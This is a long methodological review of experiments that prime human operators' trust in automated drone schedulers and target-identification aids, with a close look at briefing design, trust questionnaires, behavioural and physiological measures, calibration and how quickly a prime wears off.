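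These results resemble Clare's, where praise raised trust and complaints did not clearly lower it. The warehouse study is the exception, and its unfavourable description included concrete reasons for doubt (a new company, a first prototype, no testing) along with a forecast. A negative message probably needs such reasons to overcome people's high opinion of automation. This is a guess, because no experiment described here compares a negative message that includes reasons with the same message without them. The placebo studies also suggest that the term "AI" may raise expectations by itself, so a neutral passage is better without it.

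### Making a fair comparison

A difference between two groups shows the effect of tone only if their messages are otherwise the same. The MIT passages also differ in length and content. Excluding the introductory sentence they share, the positive passage is about 100 words long and the negative one about 165. The positive comments are mostly about speed and ease of use, while the negative ones are mostly about bad plans and the wish for manual control. One negative comment also refers to "the superior reasoning capacity of humans", which could raise readers' confidence in themselves regardless of what they think of the scheduler.

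The subject of a comment can matter as much as its tone. Mayer and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which Rothbart, Evans and Fulero told people to expect either an intelligent group or a friendly one. Those who expected intelligence later rated the group as more intelligent. Similarly, readers of the positive MIT passage may have looked for fast plans, and readers of the negative one for bad plans. Matched passages should make the same points in the same order, as the warehouse descriptions did.

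An experiment also needs a group that reads a neutral passage, which the MIT experiment lacked, and a group that reads nothing. Comparing these two groups shows the effect of reading any passage, and comparing the favourable or unfavourable passage with the neutral one shows the effect of its tone.

Neutral text is harder to write than it seems. In the second study by Mayer and colleagues, participants used a collision-warning system for a tractor. One group heard a favourable description, another an unfavourable one, and a third received the "standard" instructions that many automation experiments use. The standard group learned that the system was highly reliable but could make errors. Only this group learned the difference between a miss and a false alarm, so it differed from the others in what it knew as well as in the tone of its instructions. That difference matters because, looking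 back on all three studies, the researchers concluded that specific knowledge of possible errors can make new users depend on a system less than they should.

The system itself must behave identically for every operator. An equal error rate is not enough, because some mistakes reduce trust more than others. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) cites a suggestion by Madhavan and Wiegmann that trust falls when automation gets a seemingly easy target wrong. The system should therefore make its errors on the same targets, in the same order. This is simple to arrange with a fixed set of photographs but impossible with a scheduler like the one at MIT, since an operator who asks for more plans sees more of its mistakes. By the end of such a mission, the groups may differ in trust partly because they have had different experiences.

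For this reason, the most informative measurement is a manipulation check, which tests whether the message changed expectations as intended. Mayer and colleagues asked people to predict how often the system would be right, how much they would rely on it and how likely it was to make an error. An experiment on target decisions should also ask operators about their own ability and about each function that the message did not mention.

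Wilson and colleagues gave 22 US Army drone operators a simulated target-identification system that was either 90 or 70 percent accurate. A real difference in performance should be more convincing than a paragraph of text, but it did not produce the intended difference in trust between the two groups. There were signs that it had more effect on tired operators. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but without trust ratings the researchers would not have known there was a problem. A pilot test on people who will not take part in the main experiment is a simple precaution against a manipulation that fails.

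Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Someone who reads six complaints about a scheduler and then has to rate it can work out which answer fits. Several precautions help:

- Put the trust questions among others about the display, the controls and the mission.
- Have people read the message on a screen, so that the person running the session doesn't know which version they received.
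- Ask at the end what they thought the experiment was about, and check whether the results hold without those who guessed correctly.
- Record behaviour as well as ratings, because people are less likely to adjust hundreds of small actions to please an experimenter.

The manipulation check can reveal the study's purpose or make participants think about trust when they otherwise would not. One solution is to give the check to a random half of participants and see whether the other half behave differently during the mission.

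### Rewriting the MIT passages

The table below applies these rules to Clare's experiment. All three passages would open with the same sentence: "Here are some comments by people who have used the automated scheduler, which assigns tasks to the vehicles." Each would then give four ten-word comments on the same four subjects.

| Subject | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of vehicle | It usually sent the vehicle that I would have picked. | It chose which vehicle to send to each new task. | It seldom sent the vehicle that I would have picked. |
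| Idle vehicles | It kept the vehicles busy when there were tasks waiting. | It divided up the waiting tasks among the four vehicles. | It left some vehicles idle when there were tasks waiting. |
| Clarity | I could usually see why it had made a plan. | I could see each plan on screen before accepting it. | I could seldom see why it had made a plan. |
| Searching | It searched the parts of the map that seemed important. | It planned the routes that the vehicles took when searching. | It neglected the parts of the map that seemed important. |

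These comments are invented to show the pattern. An experimenter could get real ones by asking earlier users about each of the four topics and choosing answers that fit the pattern. If no answers fit, the experimenter could use invented comments, but should tell participants afterwards that the comments were made up.

The set deliberately leaves out some of Clare's material. It includes no reports of simply accepting the plans or having to trick the scheduler, so readers have no habits to copy. It also includes nothing about human reasoning, and it omits the opening statistics because 87 percent (for speed) and 53 percent (for disagreement with the plans) came from different questions. If an experimenter wants a number, all readers should get a result from the same question, worded to stress either the successes or the failures.

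The matched passages are also milder than the originals, so they may change expectations less. Before the main experiment, a separate group should read one passage each and predict how often they would agree with the scheduler's plans. If the predictions hardly differ between passages, the experimenter can strengthen the passages equally, for example by giving a reason for each comment.

Adding a fourth group that reads nothing could narrow down the cause of the mistaken attacks at MIT. If operators who read the neutral passage also fired at forbidden targets more often than those who read nothing, the likely cause would be reading about the scheduler just before the mission. If only the unfavourable passage increased these mistakes, tone would matter. If none of the passages increased them, the next step would be to test what the rewriting removed, starting with the remark about having to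 trick the scheduler.

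## Measuring trust before, during and after a mission

Clare switched from short trust ratings to a longer survey at the end of the experiment, so it is hard to tell whether the effect of the favourable passage had worn off. Asking the same questions at every stage can avoid this problem. Experimenters can then compare the answers with what operators do.

### The standard questionnaire

Clare measured trust with the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury introduced in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (2000). People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust, for example "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, for example "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system".

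Some researchers reverse the distrust answers, so that a 2 counts as a 6, and average all 12 answers into a single trust score. Others average the first five into a distrust score and the last seven into a trust score. A single score can hide large differences between operators. Suppose one operator knows little about a system and averages 3 on the trust statements and 2 on the distrust statements. Another has seen it do some jobs well and others badly, and averages 5 on trust and 4.8 on distrust. Both operators get a single score of 4.25.

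Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two were almost perfectly opposed in their data, with a correlation of about −0.95. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) found a weaker correlation of −0.70 after showing 1,485 people in the United States videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one behaving well and the other badly. A statistical model that separated trust from distrust also fitted the answers better than one that combined them. The researchers advise against calculating an overall score, but concede that the wording could have produced the same pattern, because people sometimes misread negative statements.

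McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found that the statements fell into two groups, but still judged the overall average valid. In their studies, people read about AI systems that performed well or badly, or that acted fairly or unfairly. The average was higher for the better systems and predicted whether people intended to use a system.

It seems best for priming experiments to report the two scores separately, because an unfavourable message might make operators warier without making them think the system is less dependable. The overall average would then be given only for comparison with older work. Clare reported a single test on the whole survey, which could not have shown such a difference.

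The questionnaire may also inflate trust ratings. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that it was skewed towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. One possible cause is the fixed order, in which all the negative statements come before the positive ones. Someone who has just denied that a scheduler is deceptive may then rate it more generously. Shuffling the statements for each participant would address the effect of order, but not any bias from the wording.

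A skew that affects every group equally does not create a difference between them, but it means that a score above 4 does not necessarily indicate trust. It also leaves less room for a favourable message to raise the score.

Some of the statements also suit a drone scheduler poorly. "Underhanded" and "integrity" imply that the system has intentions. Agreeing with "I am familiar with the system" raises the trust score, so the score could rise over a mission only because operators have become more familiar with the system, even a bad one. Reviewers for a George Mason University database of such scales add that Jian and colleagues tested only words and did not report how they turned those words into statements.

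The questionnaire can also fail to distinguish systems that really differ. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment with Army drone operators, it showed no significant difference in trust between users of the more and less accurate systems (p = 0.77), and neither did a second trust questionnaire (p = 0.82). Answers to two individual questions did differ. Operators of the more accurate system rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when they were unsure. Single questions may be more sensitive because they are more specific. But the operators answered many questions, and with 11 people in each group, answers to one or two could easily have differed by chance.

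A general questionnaire also leaves out much of what soldiers worry about. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 US soldiers at six events, ranging from tabletop exercises to live fire. They wrote new questions that compared an AI weapon with a human "battle buddy" at tasks such as preventing friendly fire and giving covering fire. The answers fell into four groups that did not closely resemble trust, and the researchers concluded that their questionnaire might not measure trust clearly. They attributed this partly to questions that asked two things at once. Even if its wording is relevant to soldiers, a new questionnaire needs testing before anyone uses it to compare briefings.

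Their timing is easier to recommend. At one exercise, soldiers answered before training, after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions. A priming experiment could similarly measure trust before the message, straight after it, after practice and after each mission. Twelve statements are a lot to repeat that often, so McGrath and colleagues developed a short form with three, which cover confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. The short form distinguished good systems from bad ones about as well as the full version, but they tested it only against what people said they would do, so it may not predict what operators do under pressure. It also has no statements about distrust, which is a reason to give the full questionnaire at least once.

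### Asking during the mission

Faulty memory and knowledge of the outcome can distort ratings given after a task, according to *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*. Operators who have just learned that they destroyed a friendly vehicle may report less trust than they felt when they fired. A single rating at the end also would not show whether they trusted the system at first and lost that trust halfway through.

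Clare therefore used a pop-up window, which appeared in a corner of the map one minute into each mission and every two minutes after that. It asked for three ratings from 1 to 7:

- how well the system was performing at that moment
- how well the operator expected it to be performing
- how much the operator trusted the automated scheduler (1 for no trust, 4 for neutral and 7 for absolute trust).

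Clare wanted ratings as often as possible but decided against asking every minute. Operators typically asked the scheduler for a new plan once or twice a minute, so a pop-up every minute would have interrupted them almost as often as the main task required a decision. In pilot tests, asking every two minutes captured changes in the ratings without being too intrusive.

The pop-up could still distract operators from their orders. On this schedule, two of the windows would have appeared five and fifteen minutes into the mission, when new rules of engagement also arrived, so an operator could have been answering a question about trust instead of reading an order about when to fire. This can't explain why one group made more mistakes than the others, because every group had the same schedule. Clare also counted the time spent answering as part of the operator's workload, so the questions increased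 one of the things they were meant to help explain. An experimenter can avoid the distraction by keeping questions away from orders and strikes, and can estimate the added workload by running some missions without questions.

The wording is also ambiguous. The first two questions refer to "the system", which could mean the scheduler, the drones, the sensors or the whole team including the operator. Clare at one point called the answers to the first question "self-performance ratings". The trust question names the scheduler but does not distinguish between trusting it to plan quickly and to plan well. A single trust rating would be even harder to interpret for software that also identifies targets, because an operator might trust its routes but doubt its labels.

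#### A score that operators can change at any time

In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) let operators update their rating whenever their trust changed. Their Continuous Online Numerical Score runs from 1 (no trust in the system's recommendations) to 5 (total trust). Operators pressed one key to raise the score by a point, another to lower it and a third to leave it unchanged. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after the mission started and 30 seconds after each report. If an operator ignored it for a minute, a researcher reminded them aloud.

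The researchers analysed data from 28 people, 11 of them with military service, who used simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Each person ran four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. The software recommended flight paths, and every three minutes it switched between good recommendations and poor ones that might send drones through smoke or out of the search area. Participants did not know that the quality would change.

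Participants could accept a set of recommendations without reading it, reject it without reading it, or read it first. The researchers took these choices as signs of high, very low and moderately low trust, respectively. Participants' most recent trust score was related to what they did next (p < 0.001), and they accepted more recommendations unread when their score was higher.

This is encouraging, but the relationship was modest, and participants mostly behaved in one way, reading 81 percent of the 841 sets before deciding. They rejected 96 sets without reading them and accepted 23. The test also treated each response as independent, although 28 people supplied hundreds of them, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Trust scores did not correlate meaningfully with mission performance.

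The score was less continuous than its name implies, because participants too often ignored the prompt until a researcher stepped in. Hartzler and colleagues reported this problem and noted that the reminders may have added an unknown amount of workload. An unchanged score may mean that the operator's trust has not changed or that the operator forgot to update it. Recording the time of every key press, including presses of the "no change" key, at least shows how old each score is.

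#### The test in an F-16 simulator

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tried the score on a task that included choosing targets. Half of their 28 participants were military pilots, with about 1,600 flight hours on average, and half had little or no flying experience. Each participant supervised four autonomous aircraft from an F-16 simulator in missions against enemy air defences. The system combined the aircraft's sensor data into a confidence figure for each of five possible targets, some of which were decoys. A figure above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack.

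Participants could check the figure against the individual sensor readings. After they attacked a target or dismissed it as a decoy, they learned from a message whether they had been right. They entered a trust score on a tablet whenever they liked, and the score blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the recommendations were accurate throughout or at first, and 2.37 in the two where they were inaccurate throughout or at first (p < 0.01). The paper's table and text disagree about which recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions. The difference in trust makes sense if the text is right, but the table lists one of the two higher-trust missions as inaccurate throughout.

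These averages also gave extra weight to scores entered soon after a message about whether the participant had been right. That makes the averages more sensitive to the system's mistakes, but they could also end up measuring how people felt about the latest result rather than their trust.

The score correlated fairly well with a trust questionnaire that participants filled in after each mission (r = 0.59). The score was not significantly related to how accurately participants identified targets or how often they followed recommendations, but the questionnaire was related to both (r = 0.41 and r = 0.48). Scielzo and Lin still wrote in their discussion that both measures were related to performance. They work for CAE USA, which funded the study and employed most of the researchers who introduced the score. An independent test would be useful, preferably with the averaging method fixed in advance.

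For now, the continuous score seems good at detecting that a system has become visibly better or worse. There is less reason to think it could detect the small effect of a page of comments or predict a particular decision to attack.

Researchers can also ask participants to rate their trust after each event. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a study of automated driving, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each driving event or uneventful stretch of road, giving ten ratings in the first drive and seven in the second. This shows more directly how an event affects trust. But operators in a drone mission create many of their own events, so those who do more would also get more questions. Ratings taken on a fixed schedule are easier to compare across groups, and an experimenter could add a few questions after events that every operator will experience.

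### Checking, accepting and overriding

Operators' behaviour can show whether the trust they report affects how they use a system. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review covering 30 years of research, recommends measuring both behaviour and self-reported trust because people's ratings correspond imperfectly to how much they rely on a system. Software can record behaviour without interrupting operators, but each action may have causes other than trust.

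| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the evidence before deciding | Less trust | The operator has time to spare or orders to check |
| Accepting without checking | More trust | The operator is too busy to check |
| Overriding a recommendation | Less trust | The recommendation is wrong |
| Accepting quickly | More trust | The case is easy or time is short |

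Workload is the most serious problem for an experimenter studying mistaken engagements, because it could both change how operators respond to recommendations and cause the mistakes. Hartzler and colleagues doubled the number of drones from four to eight and found no difference in trust scores or in responses to recommendations. But their participants had time to read most recommendations even with eight drones. The researchers warned that operators under continuous overload would have to accept recommendations even when they had little trust.

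In the same experiment, participants who read a recommendation before deciding were more likely to accept good ones than poor ones. This shows that they could tell a good flight path from a bad one, but it is weak evidence of their trust. Hartzler and colleagues therefore measured trust only by whether participants chose to read the recommendation.

An experiment on target decisions could give every operator the same labels on the same images and record whether they opened the evidence, how long they looked at it and what they decided. It would also record how many other tasks were waiting at the time, so that the experimenter could compare operators who were equally busy. If a favourable briefing reduced checking even when nothing else needed attention, higher trust would be a more convincing explanation than workload.

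This is harder with a scheduler, because operators who ask for different plans then face different choices. The share of plans they accept unchanged may be the nearest equivalent. Mouse clicks are a weaker sign, since the gamers in Clare's study may have clicked more often because they were used to taking control.

### Heart rate, gaze and brain activity

Questionnaires work only if people recognise how much they trust a system, as *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) points out. Signals from the body might avoid this problem and could be recorded throughout a mission, but none of them is specific to trust.

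Researchers who infer trust from heart rate or sweating usually infer stress first, then use it to estimate trust. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) explains that greater variation in the time between heartbeats and lower electrical conductance of the skin indicate calm, which is associated with trust. This might work for someone reading health advice at a desk, but an operator on an armed mission can trust the software completely and still have a racing heart because a strike is seconds away.

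The F-16 experiment shows that this method needs more development. The simulator's metal shell blocked much of the wireless signal, and the researchers had usable heart data only for the pilots. They compared heart rate within 30 seconds of a message about a target with the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They did not test whether heart rate was correlated with the pilots' trust scores. The result does not show that heart rate tracks trust, because news about an attack could affect a pilot's pulse without affecting trust.

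Gaze is also an ambiguous measure of trust. Operators who look at an instrument less often may trust the automation more, or their task may no longer require them to look. In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, a study of young men, participants spent 32 percent of the time looking at the mechanical instruments under partial automation, 7 percent under full automation and less than 1 percent under manual control. They looked least when the automation was off, so looking less does not always mean trusting the automation more. Gaze is therefore safer for comparing trust between groups who do the same task at the same level of automation, such as two groups who have read different briefings.

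Brain recordings have matched stated trust more closely, at least in the laboratory. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, people did a simple attention task with a computer model that sometimes made errors. One brain response depended on whether they noticed the errors, and another varied with the model's reliability and correlated with their trust ratings. It would be useful to distinguish errors an operator missed from errors they noticed but forgave, because an operator who never noticed the software's mistakes has had no reason to lose trust in it.

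Other researchers use electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) to estimate trust moment by moment, but they still need ratings to interpret the recordings. In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, the researchers built a separate model for each person because they did not consider ratings comparable between people. Such a model could fill the gaps between ratings, but it can't correct them, since any bias in the ratings becomes part of the model. Using a separate model for each person also makes it difficult to compare two groups of operators.

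For most experiments on briefings, ratings and recorded actions are a better use of effort than eye tracking. Eye tracking is worth adding when researchers want to know whether operators looked at the orders or the evidence, because it can measure this without any assumption about trust.

### Calculating calibration

None of these instruments directly shows whether an operator's trust is justified. To judge that, the experimenter also needs to know how good the system is and how good the operator thinks it is.

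In a hypothetical experiment, two operators, A and B, use software that labels vehicles as hostile or friendly and is right 80 percent of the time. They rate their trust from 1 to 7 every two minutes. After the last rating, the experimenter asks, "Of the next 100 labels, how many do you think will be correct?"

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust at minute 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Trust at minute 3 | 3 | 5 |
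| Trust at minute 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust at minute 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Trust at minute 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **Mean trust** | **4.0** | **4.0** |
| **Slope, in points per minute** | **+0.3** | **−0.3** |
| Estimated reliability | 95% | 78% |
| True reliability | 80% | 80% |
| **Gap, in percentage points** | **+15** | **−2** |

Each operator's five ratings add up to 20, so both have a mean of 4 (20 divided by five). The mean alone does not distinguish the two operators.

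The slope is that of the straight line that best fits the ratings. For operator A, subtracting the average minute (5) from each minute gives −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and subtracting the average rating (4) from each rating gives −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying each minute difference by the matching rating difference and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 12. Dividing this by the sum of the squared minute differences (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40) gives a slope of 0.3. Operator A therefore gained 0.3 points of trust per minute, and operator B lost trust at the same rate.

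B's estimate is almost exactly right, although an experimenter might take B's falling trust as a sign of trouble. A overestimates the software by 15 points. If the software were right 95 percent of the time, the same answers would make A perfectly calibrated and put B 17 points too low, but each operator's mean and slope would be unchanged. Only the gap measures calibration, because the mean and slope don't take the software's real performance into account. The trust ratings can't replace the estimates, since there is no known percentage that corresponds to a 4 out of 7.

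The gap concerns a belief about the software, while trust in Lee and See's sense is an attitude that such beliefs help to form. An operator could estimate the software's reliability correctly and still feel uneasy about depending on it, which is a reason to record both the estimate and the attitude.

When averaging over a group, the experimenter should first take the absolute value of each operator's calibration error. Otherwise, one operator whose trust is 20 points too high and another whose trust is 20 points too low would average out to perfect calibration. The signed average is still worth reporting because it shows whether a briefing pushed people towards overtrust or undertrust.

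It also helps to record what each operator has seen. If A saw 20 labels and 19 happened to be correct, A's estimate of 95 percent was reasonable, and the remedy would be more practice or a better briefing. If only 16 were correct, A missed or discounted some errors.

An overall percentage can also hide the errors that matter most. Software might be right about nearly all the vehicles it labels friendly but only two-thirds of those it labels hostile. An experimenter studying mistaken engagements should ask operators separately how accurate they think the "hostile" labels are, and compare their answers with the labels' true accuracy for the same mix of vehicles.

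A scheduler produces no labels to mark as right or wrong, so an experimenter could instead ask operators how much of the area they think it would cover if they accepted all its plans and added nothing. In Clare's simulation, a mission without human guidance covered 56.2 percent of the area. An operator who answered 75 percent would therefore be overestimating the scheduler by almost 19 percentage points, whatever trust rating that operator gave.

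## Tracking how long a prime lasts

An operator who reads in a briefing that a system is poor, and then watches it work well, accumulates evidence against the briefing. How fast that experience replaces the briefing determines how long the briefing matters and when an experimenter has to measure its effect. Published estimates of how long the effect lasts range from about twenty minutes to at least four days, partly because researchers measured different things.

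### False figures over several days

One direct test is to give people a false reliability figure and see how long they believe it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, had people do two tasks at once with an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. They told some participants it was 60 percent reliable, others 75 percent and others 90 percent. One experiment ran for two days and another for four.

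At the start, people's expectations followed the introduction. After the first day, the estimates of those who had heard 90 percent no longer differed detectably from the aid's real reliability. Those who had heard 60 percent kept underestimating it until the end of both experiments.

Errors may be more noticeable than successes, so experience may correct optimism faster than pessimism. But people may also underestimate imperfect aids regardless of what they have heard about them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) describes this tendency and suggests that the perfect automation schema may cause it.

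Suppose experience moves everyone's estimate towards 70 percent for an aid that is right 75 percent of the time. People who start at 90 percent would pass the true figure on the way down, while people who start at 60 percent would never reach it. The first group would look better calibrated even though both groups were learning in the same way. If estimates also fall below 75 percent in the group that was told the true figure, the false introduction is only part of the reason for the low estimates.

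The false figures had little effect on compliance or reliance, both of which generally stayed level or rose with experience. This is surprising because, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75 percent of the time can leave people worse off than having no aid. Anyone who believed the 60 percent figure therefore had a reason to ignore the aid. However, people with two tasks often follow a mediocre aid because it frees their attention for the other task, so a low opinion of an aid does not always reduce its use.

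### Eighty minutes in a simulated warehouse

In their third study, Mayer and colleagues found almost the reverse, that descriptions of a system did change how much people used it, at least early on. Sixty younger adults (average age 21) and 60 older adults (average age 71) each managed a simulated warehouse. They matched bar codes on arriving packages while trucks filled up at unpredictable speeds. An aid signalled when a truck was full, and the participant then had ten seconds to send it off. Participants could look inside the truck by holding down a key, but this hid the packages and took time.

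Participants first heard a favourable description of the aid, an unfavourable one or the "standard" instructions about misses and false alarms. They then practised with an aid that made no mistakes. After that, each person handled 160 trucks in four blocks of about 20 minutes. The aid was right 90 percent of the time in the first three blocks and 60 percent in the last. Its errors were all false alarms for half of the participants and all misses for the other half.

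In the first block, younger adults depended on the aid 58 percent of the time after hearing the favourable description, 41 percent after the unfavourable description and 35 percent after the standard instructions. The favourable group differed significantly from both others. The descriptions affected both compliance with the aid's signals and reliance on its silence.

By the second block, neither measure differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers concluded that the effect had worn off. The compliance averages make this less certain:

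| Compliance of younger adults | Favourable | Unfavourable | Standard | Favourable minus unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 70.0% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 15.8 points |
| Block 2 | 62.1% | 46.6% | 54.6% | 15.5 points |
| Block 3 | 58.0% | 47.5% | 54.3% | 10.5 points |

(The first row is worked out from the study's comparisons between groups and its overall average, because the group averages printed for that block are inconsistent with both.)

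The difference between the favourable and unfavourable groups was almost the same in the second block as in the first. With 20 people in each group and very large variation between individuals, a 15-point difference can easily fail to reach significance. The study therefore shows that the effect lasted at least 20 minutes, but not that it ended then. An experimenter who claims that a prime has worn off should report the remaining difference with its margin of error, and test whether the difference shrank.

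In Mayer and colleagues' earlier tractor study, people with high expectations checked the collision-warning system about twice in 30 minutes, compared with about 31 times for people with low expectations. This difference persisted through the session even though the system made 12 errors. But the researchers could analyse only 13 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Younger adults in the warehouse task learned from experience with the aid's alarms. They complied less with an aid that gave false alarms than with one whose alarms were always right, and this difference grew from 21 points in the first block to 31, 37 and finally 45 points. They learned much less about the aid's silence. In the first block, reliance was 32 percent among people whose aid never missed a full truck and 31 percent among people whose aid sometimes did, and no clear difference appeared later. Silence,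 unlike an alarm, gives people no cue to check, so a prime about missed targets might outlast one about false alarms, though the study did not test this.

The standard group, who had learned about the two kinds of error, had about the same expectations of the aid as the favourable group, but used it less than any other group in the first block. A questionnaire alone would not have shown this effect. Among older adults, the standard group's dependence on the aid was 21 points below the favourable group's, while the unfavourable group's was only 5 points below. Among younger adults, the standard and unfavourable groups did not differ significantly. The researchers suggested that people who know what an error looks like notice and remember more errors, and so come to underestimate the aid.

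### Judging reliability after every decision

Averages over 20-minute blocks or whole days don't show how beliefs change from one event to the next. In 2022, Hutchinson and colleagues published experiments in which students sorted ships on a map into six types. For each ship, the student made a choice, saw the software's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the correct answer. The student then used a slider to estimate how likely the software was to be right about the next ship.

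In the first experiment, the software was correct on 90 percent of the first 40 ships for one group and 60 percent for the other. It was then correct on 75 percent of the remaining 80 ships for both groups, and the researchers did not announce the change. The students therefore started the second stage with high or low expectations, as in the study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, but they had formed them from experience instead of a statement.

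Across these experiments, the students' estimates followed the software's true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The latest results strongly influenced the estimates, so a short run of errors could lower them considerably even if the software's long-run record was good.

These students had nearly ideal conditions for learning, because they got the right answer after every ship. Users of the MIT scheduler got no such feedback about its plans, and in a real operation it may take hours to establish who was in a vehicle. When feedback is slow or missing, operators have less evidence to correct a prime, so an experiment that gives immediate feedback may underestimate how long a briefing's effect would last in the field.

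### Trust during the MIT missions

Across all operators in the MIT experiment, trust in the scheduler fell over a 20-minute mission (p < 0.001), as did ratings of how well the system was performing. Ratings of how well operators expected it to perform fell more slowly and ended about 10 percent above perceived performance. This fits the idea that disappointment lowers trust, though two trends over the same period can't show that one caused the other.

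Individual operators' trust changed in different ways, which the average does not show. When Clare asked operators afterwards how their trust had changed, 42 percent said it had fallen, 17 percent said it had risen, 21 percent said it had done both, and 17 percent said it had stayed the same. Their answers did not depend on which passage they had read.

Clare also compared the 17 missions with the highest coverage (an average of 75.6 percent of the area) with the 15 that had the lowest (49.6 percent). Trust started lower in the high-coverage missions and stayed about the same, while in the low-coverage missions it started higher and fell until the two groups were about equal. The trends differed significantly (p = 0.006), but average trust did not (p = 0.304). As in the earlier experiment, Clare concluded that the best operators had understood the scheduler's limits early, and that the others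 had understood them too late to recover.

The favourable passage raised trust, but its readers covered as much ground as everyone else. This suggests that lower initial trust did not cause the better searching. More likely, some operators noticed the scheduler's weaknesses during practice, which both lowered their trust and showed them where to step in. A briefing that lowers trust without explaining the weaknesses would not show operators where to step in.

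### The trust model step by step

The computer model that Clare used to predict the effect of the passages treats trust as a number between 0 and 100 percent that changes throughout the mission. It works in five steps:

1. **Perceived performance (P).** The map consists of 4,150 cells, and performance is the number of new cells searched per second. The operator notices changes in this rate only after a delay.
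2. **Expected performance (E).** The operator starts with an expectation from training, experience or instructions. It then drifts slowly towards perceived performance.
3. **The gap (G).** This is the shortfall as a share of what the operator expected: G = (E − P) / E.
4. **Perceived capability (C).** An S-shaped curve turns the gap into a figure between 0 and 100 percent. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so a moderate disappointment can change the operator's view sharply, but a huge one can't push it below zero.
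5. **Trust (T).** Trust moves towards perceived capability at a rate of (C − T) / τ per second. The time constant τ (the Greek letter tau) measures how slowly trust changes.

In the version Clare fitted to earlier missions, perceived capability is 50 percent when the gap is 13 percent. At that point, each extra percentage point of gap lowers perceived capability by three points. A standard S-shaped curve with these properties is C = 1 / (1 + e^(12(G − 0.13))), with G written as a decimal.

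Suppose an operator expects the drones to search 5 new cells per second but sees them search 4. The gap is 1/5, or 20 percent, and the curve gives a perceived capability of 30 percent, compared with 83 percent if there were no gap. If the operator's trust is 80 percent and τ is 300 seconds, trust starts to fall at (80 − 30) / 300, or about 0.17 points per second, which is roughly 10 points in the first minute. The fall slows as trust gets closer to 30 percent.

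In the full model, an operator who loses trust also creates more searches. The extra searches can improve coverage, narrow the gap and restore some trust, unless the operator becomes too busy for them to help.

The equations imply that a favourable briefing raises trust at the start, but if it also raises expectations, the same performance will look worse and trust will fall further. Clare changed only initial trust when predicting the effects of the passages. In the experiment, however, the favourable passage also raised operators' ratings of expected performance, to 10.4 percent above the control group's (p = 0.007).

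### How quickly a difference shrinks

The last step of the model gives a simple rule for how long a prime should last. Take two operators who have read different passages but have the same time constant and perceive the same capability. Subtracting one operator's trust equation from the other's removes C, because it is the same in both. If D is the difference in their trust, it changes at a rate of −D/τ, which means that after t seconds:

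D(t) = D(0) × e^(−t/τ)

The difference shrinks by the same proportion over equal periods of time, even if the scheduler gets better or worse during the mission, as long as both operators perceive the same change. The table shows this decline over a 1,200-second (20-minute) mission for three time constants from Clare's work.

| Time constant (τ) | Origin | Time until half is gone | Share left after 20 minutes | Average share during the mission |
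|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | Median of 60 fitted missions | 3.5 minutes | 2% | 25% |
| 529 seconds | Mean of the same missions | 6.1 minutes | 10% | 40% |
| 2,000 seconds | Fit to missions with a high workload | 23.1 minutes | 55% | 75% |

If a briefing made one operator's trust 20 points higher than another's, the difference at the end of the mission would be 0.4, 2 or 11 points, depending on the time constant. With the shortest time constant, a survey after the mission would show almost no difference, even if the briefing had strongly affected the first few minutes.

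The time constants are uncertain. Clare estimated them from coverage, workload and the operators' actions in experiments where operators did not rate their trust during the mission. Estimates for individual missions ranged from 1 to 1,200 seconds. These were probably the limits of the search, so in some cases the data may have done little to narrow down the true value. The 2,000-second figure comes from missions that lasted only ten minutes, and at that rate 74 percent of an initial difference would remain when the mission ended.

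The trust ratings from the later experiment do not fit the shorter time constants. With a time constant of 300 or 529 seconds, the difference in trust between readers of the favourable and unfavourable passages should average only 25 to 40 percent of its starting value during a mission. Instead, its average over the two missions was slightly larger than the difference before them. The difference had also persisted through a practice session.

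One possible reason is that trust changes more slowly than Clare's fits suggested. Another is that the two groups perceived different levels of capability. Readers of the favourable passage thought the system was performing better, although the groups covered the same area. If a passage affects what people notice about a system, C no longer cancels out and the difference can last much longer. Comparing the groups at each two-minute rating, instead of averaging the ratings over the mission or relying on the final survey, would show whether the difference was shrinking.

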